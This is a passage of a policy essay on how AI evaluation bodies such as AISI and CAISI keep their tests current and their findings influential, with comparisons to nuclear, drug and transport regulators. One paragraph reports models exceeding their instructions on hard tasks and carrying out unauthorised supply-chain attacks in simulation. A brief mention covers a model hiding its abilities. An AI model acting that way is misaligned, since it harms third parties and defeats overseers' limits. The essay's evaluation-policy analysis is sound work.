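Nuclear regulators have a longer tradition of checking the industry's assumptions by experiment. In 1970 and 1971 researchers working for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, simulated a burst cooling pipe on a small mock-up in Idaho. Emergency cooling water failed to reach the model of the core. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in important ways, but the results still led the commission to issue stricter cooling requirements. When Congress replaced the commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission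 in 1974, the law gave the new agency its own research office.

AISI's research has also found behaviour that a developer's test missed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software or suppliers that they trust. The two tests put the model in different situations, so both results can be right, but someone with only OpenAI's figures might have thought that the problem had gone away.

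Hands-on work can teach staff things that reading about a model would not. In a two-week exercise, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real faults. The exercise also gave people outside the cyber team experience with the latest models.

Giving evaluators time for research is fairly cheap. If AISI's 100 technical staff each spent a day a week on it, the time would equal 20 full-time jobs. At an average salary of £105,000, that would be £2.1 million a year, or about 3% of AISI's budget. The bigger drawback is that staff would have less time for evaluations.

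### Early access, computing and shared tools

Early access to new models keeps evaluators from falling behind. An institute could rely on open-weight models instead, but AISI finds that these trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. With a major release every two months, the institute would still be two or three releases out of date.

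Computing costs less than many people expect. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch's successor to Tier 4, limits spending to $300 per model on each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. That is at most $20,400 per model, about a tenth of the salary IFP assumed for one CAISI employee. Long tests of hundreds of cooperating agents cost much more, and an evaluator that runs large open models itself must own or rent chips. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that reduces computing by ending a test once the result is precise enough and continuing where it is still uncertain.

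Shared software also saves evaluators time. AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in 2024. Inspect separates the task, the way the model attempts it and the way a scorer marks the answer. An evaluator can therefore run a new model on old tasks without rewriting them, or change how models attempt a task as they get better at using tools and keep the rest. Inspect can also run an agent in an isolated environment and record what it does, so that colleagues can check the result later.

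Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard and lower costs for new evaluation firms. METR has already moved to Inspect from software it built itself. The main danger is that a mistake in the shared software could affect many evaluators at once, and they might take their matching results as confirmation. They would be sensible to repeat a few important tests with different software. Inspect also doesn't keep the tasks difficult, and publishing them lets developers train on them.

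Outside grants and contracts bring in knowledge that an institute lacks. SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, so AISI didn't have to employ every specialist it needed. This help made the network more realistic and the result therefore more worrying, but it didn't make the test last longer. Grants suit questions that may take researchers a year or more to answer, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. An institute that gives grants still needs staff who can understand the answers and turn them into working tests.

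Short-term specialists bring the latest knowledge, but it starts to go out of date once they leave their old jobs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is famous for hiring technical managers for only a few years at a time. Its success makes the idea attractive, but DARPA funds new technology and does not have to judge companies' safety claims. An evaluation body would gain more from its short-term staff if it required them to teach permanent colleagues, document how their tests worked and leave work that others could update. Fellows can do the same on a smaller scale.

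### Rules that force renewal

A body may keep using an old method because replacing it is expensive. Ohio's HB 628, a bill introduced in December 2025, addresses this problem. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, it would create a voluntary licence for independent verification organisations that show they have rigorous methods and are independent of the AI industry. The state could revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete. The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act contains a similar rule.

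Either rule would need clear criteria for when a test is obsolete. Otherwise a licensing agency with few experts might never apply the rule, or might apply it against a verifier whose findings it disliked. One possible criterion is that a verifier may no longer use a test to argue that a model lacks an ability once several leading models score above 90% on it. A test could also become obsolete if there is evidence that its questions have leaked, or if more than a certain share of them contain errors. FrontierMath had such errors for well over a year before Epoch corrected them.

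Revoking a verifier's licence is also a harsh penalty for a problem that every verifier will have. If a firm could lose its licence by admitting that a test no longer works, it would have a reason to say nothing. A better rule would require verifiers to report such tests and replace them within a few months. Only verifiers that hid the problem or didn't fix it would lose their licences.

Two studies published in *JAMA* in 2014 found little benefit from making doctors recertify. They compared American specialists in internal medicine who qualified before 1990, and so kept their certificates for life, with later ones, who had to renew theirs every ten years. In one study, both groups' patients were about equally likely to need hospital treatment for conditions that good care can often prevent, though the cost of care grew slightly more slowly for patients of doctors who had to recertify. The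 other found no difference on ten measures of care among doctors at four veterans' medical centres. Recertification might do more for AI evaluators, because AI changes faster than medical knowledge, but these results still suggest that a body should put more effort into giving evaluators current work than into making them resit exams.

Standards usually have review dates too, but these are often years apart. The International Organization for Standardization normally reviews its standards at least every five years. On that schedule, its 2023 standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, would be due for review by 2028.

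Fixed audit dates work badly even when they are closer together. If a developer releases a major model every two months, an annual audit like the one in Illinois would examine one release in six, and a six-monthly audit one in three. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to reassess a model whenever the developer deploys an updated version. Brundage and colleagues would attach to each audit finding a list of the assumptions it depends on, and cancel the finding automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a model was safe because it had no internet access would lapse when the developer connected it.

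Brundage and colleagues would also vary the type of check. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals, with an extra review after a serious incident or major release. Software would monitor what changes daily. This would be cheaper than repeating a full audit for every update, but auditors would have to be able to trust the developer's software or install their own.

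### Keeping old and new results comparable

If evaluators keep replacing their tests, they may struggle to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous or the new tests are just easier. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up depended on comparing models over more than two years. Nobody could have made such an estimate from unrelated tests that were each used for only six months.

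When evaluators change a test, they usually run the old and new versions on some of the same models. METR did this in early 2026 when it added longer tasks to its time-horizon test and moved to the Inspect evaluation framework. It retested many earlier models so it could separate the effect of the new test from the models' progress.

Epoch uses a similar idea to place models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the basic formula:

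expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Researchers estimate all these numbers together from many models' scores on many tests, so the C values of two models that never took the same test can be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

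In this invented example, a is 0.15 for both tests:

| Model's capability (C) | Old test (D = 140) | New test (D = 165) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 82% | 10% |
| 160 | 95% | 32% |
| 170 | 99% | 68% |

The two stronger models score almost the same on the old test but 36 points apart on the new one. Because all three models took both tests, an evaluator can see that the new test is harder and that the models haven't got worse.

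A single capability score can hide important differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A safety evaluator would need separate scales for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, though there may be too few tests to build a good scale for some of them.

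Evaluators also need to record how they ran a test, because the set-up can change the score. According to EconoTimes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter for the developer's system. That gap is larger than many differences between generations of models. A body could run each model once with a fixed set-up, to compare it with earlier models, and once with the best available set-up, to see how dangerous it could be.

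*FrontierMath Erdős* takes the first approach. Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same problems, the same budget and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The test should last longer than Tier 4 did, because nobody had solved any of its problems by August 2026. However, mathematicians may now solve some of them and publish the answers.

A test can also stay useful for longer if part of it is kept secret. Before the revision, Epoch AI tested models on 48 Tier 4 problems, 28 of which OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that the model benefited from seeing the questions. Epoch could not have checked this without the secret problems.

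All these comparisons require evaluators to run old models on new tests, but developers often withdraw old models to free up computing capacity. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserving a model does not mean letting outsiders use it, so evaluation bodies should ask for continued access to retired models when they negotiate access to new ones.

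## Whether experts' findings carry weight

An evaluation body can have good staff, steady funding and up-to-date tests and still have no effect. Its managers may overrule its experts, someone with authority over it may stop it from publishing, or the people who decide whether a model is safe to release may ignore its findings.

### The Alzheimer's drug that advisers rejected

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because early results suggested that the drug would not work. A fuller analysis later found that, in one trial, patients on a high dose had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo. The other trial, which had almost the same design, found no benefit.

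The FDA's medical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statisticians did not. Eight of the outside experts voted that the trial, considered alone, did not provide strong evidence, one voted that it did, and two were uncertain. None thought it reasonable to treat the trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug because it changes something in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee whether clearing amyloid was good enough evidence, and officials had told the committee at its meeting that they were not relying on it. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

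The FDA's leaders had some scientific grounds for their decision. In a later trial of about 1,800 people, lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27%. That does not prove that aducanumab works, and the FDA's decision process was poor. A congressional investigation in 2022 criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers.

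Because the votes and the statisticians' objections were public, others could act on them. In April 2022 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in approved trials. Few people took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it.

The FDA usually follows its advisers' recommendations. Joseph Daval and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that the agency's decisions matched 88% of its drug committees' votes between 2010 and 2021. It approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. An AI evaluator should likewise expect a regulator to overrule it much more often when it opposes a model's release than when it supports one, because most of the pressure on the regulator will come from the developer that wants to release the model.

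### A formal way to disagree

At America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, an employee who thinks managers have made a technical mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". The employee first raises the problem informally and then sets it out in writing. Managers appoint a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision, and the employee can suggest one of its members. After the panel reports, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to someone higher up.

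Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that newly discovered earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He said the plant should shut down until its owner proved the equipment would survive. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the NRC rejected his appeal.

Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success, though it took about ten years. In the early 1990s he warned that cracked tubes in steam generators might fail during an accident. In 2001 an advisory group concluded that the NRC could keep its existing approach to repairs but that several of his points needed more research. The agency added those points to its work plan.

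Nobody can reliably calculate from the public record how often dissenters succeed. The NRC normally publishes a case only if the employee asks it to, and employees who lost may be more likely to ask than those who won. The known cases suggest that a dissenter is more likely to get further research than to reverse a decision. Further research is useful when a nuclear plant has decades left to run, but much less useful to an evaluator who objects to the release of an AI model next week.

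The procedure also can't help people who are afraid to use it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed staff at American health agencies about political interference in their scientific work. In April 2022 it reported that some who believed they had seen interference had not reported it because they feared retaliation or did not know how. GAO recommended that the agencies create procedures for reporting interference and train staff to use them.

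### The order to stop publishing

CAISI's experts faced a different problem after 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

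A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI.

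The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither denied the report nor explained the pause. She told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

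There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks might help attackers choose a model or copy its methods. But CAISI could leave out those details and still publish its conclusions, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Stopping every report would also hide findings that carry no such risk.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings helped other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Neither appears to have replied publicly.

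CAISI was publishing again within six weeks of the Journal's story. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February. Six days later, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed AISI's older test network in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems.

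Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to check for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". The summary of the GLM-5.2 report supports Khanna, as it covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship. He also asked the Secretary to explain by 1 September why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports. There seems to have been no public answer.

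His letter is a small example of why publication matters. He quoted the Kimi K3 assessment and asked what the Commerce Department would do about the model's weak safeguards. If CAISI had shared that finding only inside the government, he might not have known to ask.

The Associated Press overstated the case in November when it reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News carried the story). NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model released in August, and practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. There is also a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

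However, all three models that CAISI has publicly assessed since June are Chinese. It still tests American frontier models, but the results are not public. The pause may have hidden less than the headlines suggested, because most of CAISI's earlier public assessments were also of Chinese models. But the public lacks CAISI's findings on the most important models, because American developers build the most capable ones.

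The government has been just as secretive about the rules for testing. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House declared the framework final on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little.

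CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. The Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the AI industry, while supporters think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since senior officials might take CAISI's advice more seriously in private while the public learned less about it.

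### Advice that nobody has to take

Even a published finding may have no effect. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a marginal part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is "legally obliged to listen" to CAISI.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been influential without the power to regulate. It investigates plane crashes, train derailments and other accidents, but cannot ground an aircraft, fine a company or change a rule. It publishes what it thinks caused each accident and recommends specific changes to named organisations. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of the 15,000 or so recommendations it has made since 1967.

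Part of the explanation is that NTSB recommendations are hard to ignore quietly. The Transportation Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will act, and give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB then publishes its assessment of the response, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and can keep a recommendation open for years. Journalists and members of Congress can look up who has refused to act.

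The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also had no power beyond its expertise. Congress created it in 1972 to explain technical subjects, and it published about 750 reports on topics from nuclear war to medical testing. Supporters said its report on the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers saved $368 million, more than 16 times OTA's annual budget. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding OTA.

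| | NTSB | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Individual accidents and safety problems | Broad questions about technology |
| Advice | Recommendations to named organisations | Mostly a choice of policies for Congress |
| Who had to reply? | The Transportation Secretary | Nobody |
| Who governed it? | Up to five members appointed by the President | Twelve members of Congress, half from each party |
| Result | More than 80% of recommendations adopted | Closed in 1995 |

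OTA's critics complained that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the same work. Some supporters of President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space also never forgave OTA for doubting, in a 1984 paper, that the plan could work. OTA usually set out options instead of recommending one, which helped it look impartial but left it with no list of successes to show when its budget was in danger.

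The law that created OTA is still in force, but this has not protected OTA, which Congress has not funded since 1995. Governments also continue to close advisory bodies. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 150 advisory committees that the Trump administration ended at science agencies in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

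The NTSB has advantages that have little to do with its procedures. It usually arrives after a disaster, when the public wants something done, and few politicians would want to be blamed for abolishing it when the next crash happens. It can also compel companies to hand over evidence. METR had no such power when it investigated OpenAI's agents, and it got only six days on site.

The 80% figure also calls for some caution, because it counts small changes equally with large ones and investigators may avoid recommending things they know an agency will reject. Some of the most important recommendations took decades to carry out. Around 1970, the NTSB began calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them on many lines until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

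An AI evaluation body could still copy the NTSB's method. "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network" is an important finding, but it leaves open what anyone should do about it. The evaluators could also recommend that OpenAI restrict a particular capability until it has fixed a particular safeguard, and then report whether the company accepted or refused.

### France moves its experts into the regulator

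An adviser may have more influence if it belongs to the organisation that makes the decision. In France, an institute called IRSN, with about 1,700 staff, used to research nuclear safety and give technical advice to the regulator, ASN, which had about 500 staff and decided what plants had to do. On 1 January 2025, the government merged most of IRSN with ASN to form a single authority, ASNR.

The government was planning at least six new reactors and wanted faster decisions. It first proposed the merger in early 2023, but staff went on strike and parliament rejected it. Parliament narrowly passed a new version in 2024.

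Supporters argued that two organisations wasted time passing files back and forth and competed for the same scarce specialists. In a single authority, an engineer who notices a problem can tell the decision-makers before finishing a formal opinion. Other countries already worked this way. The NRC has its own experts, and Japan merged a technical organisation into its nuclear regulator in 2014, after the Fukushima disaster, partly because the regulator needed more expertise.

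Opponents, who included IRSN's unions and many of its scientists, worried that the public would no longer see where the regulator had departed from expert advice. IRSN had published its opinions, so anyone could compare them with ASN's decisions. If ASN accepted a weaker safety measure than IRSN had advised, it had to defend the difference. Experts who worked for the regulator might adjust their advice before anyone outside saw it. Opponents also thought it unwise to reorganise nuclear safety just as France was starting its largest building programme in decades.

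The law is meant to keep some of the old separation. ASNR must distinguish the people who assess a case from the people who prepare the decision, and it must publish the results of its expert assessments. But the authority's internal rules determine important details, such as when to publish. If an assessment comes out before the decision, the public can use it to question the regulator while the result can still change.

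It is too early to say whether the merger has made French reactors more or less safe, and serious accidents are so rare that the safety record may never show it. A more practical test is whether ASNR ever publishes an expert assessment that conflicts with its decision. If it publishes none over several years, it is probably keeping disagreements internal, since its experts and decision-makers are unlikely to agree every time.

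Countries that want an AI regulator face the same choice. Britain could give AISI legal powers or create a regulator that takes advice from it. A body that both evaluates and regulates would probably act faster, but it would need a rule that evaluators finish and sign their report before officials decide, and that nobody may edit it afterwards.

### Which protections would help

A fixed term is meant to let a leader deliver bad news without fear of dismissal. ASNR's five commissioners serve six years and cannot have a second term, so they have no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. A fixed term protects a leader only if the courts enforce it, and in the United States this protection has become weak. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and in June he dismissed a nuclear commissioner.

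It also does nothing about a vacancy in the director's post. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, and that the head of NIST would fill in. The head of NIST was still doing both jobs in November. A law could set a deadline for filling the post and put the most senior technical employee in charge until then.

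Another common suggestion is to put technical people on the governing board. At least three of the NTSB's five members must have expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering, which helps them question their investigators and defend the findings in public. But leaders with technical backgrounds can still overrule experts, as the doctors and scientists leading the FDA did when it approved aducanumab, so a more technical leadership might well have made the same decision. The requirement would be more useful for a body like CAISI, whose advice competes with that of presidential aides who may not understand the tests.

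Better evidence supports a duty to publish. Publication did not stop the FDA from approving aducanumab, but it gave Medicare and Congress the information to respond. Publishing also helps scientists build the kind of public reputation that, in Carpenter's account, made the FDA hard to ignore. CAISI has no such duty. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page that lists the centre's tasks under its new name, gives it the task of leading evaluations of American and foreign systems but does not require it to release the results.

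The bill to put CAISI into law might not change this. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the bill would offer developers confidential evaluations and protect the information they share from public disclosure. Some confidentiality makes sense while testing is voluntary, because a developer that fears bad publicity may refuse to take part. But not all developers want secrecy. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI about a week before news of the pause.

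A workable rule would require the body to publish its main conclusions by the day a model is released, or within a few weeks if it tests the model later. The body could leave out details that would help an attacker, as long as it told readers about the gaps, as METR did at Anthropic. But the exceptions should be narrower than those that let the company remove most of METR's best evidence. Someone outside the government of the day, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, could check that officials were not using secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

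Protecting dissent takes little effort and is worth doing, even though dissenters usually lose. In 2016 Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, formally objected when his superior, Janet Woodcock, decided to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The FDA's commissioner sided with Woodcock, but the agency published the whole argument with the approval, so doctors could read why some of its scientists thought the evidence was too weak. An AI evaluation body could let any member of a testing team attach a short dissent to the report, and ban managers from punishing the author. It would have to settle disputes in days, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows months.

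The protection evaluation bodies most clearly lack is a requirement that someone respond to their findings. The NTSB's 90-day deadline for responses would be too slow for AI, since a developer might have replaced the model by then. If evaluators make a serious finding before a model is released, the developer should have to reply before releasing it, explaining what it has fixed and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Any minister or regulator with the power to stop the release should reply too. A developer could still send an empty answer, so the evaluators should publish their own judgement of whether the response is good enough, as the NTSB does.
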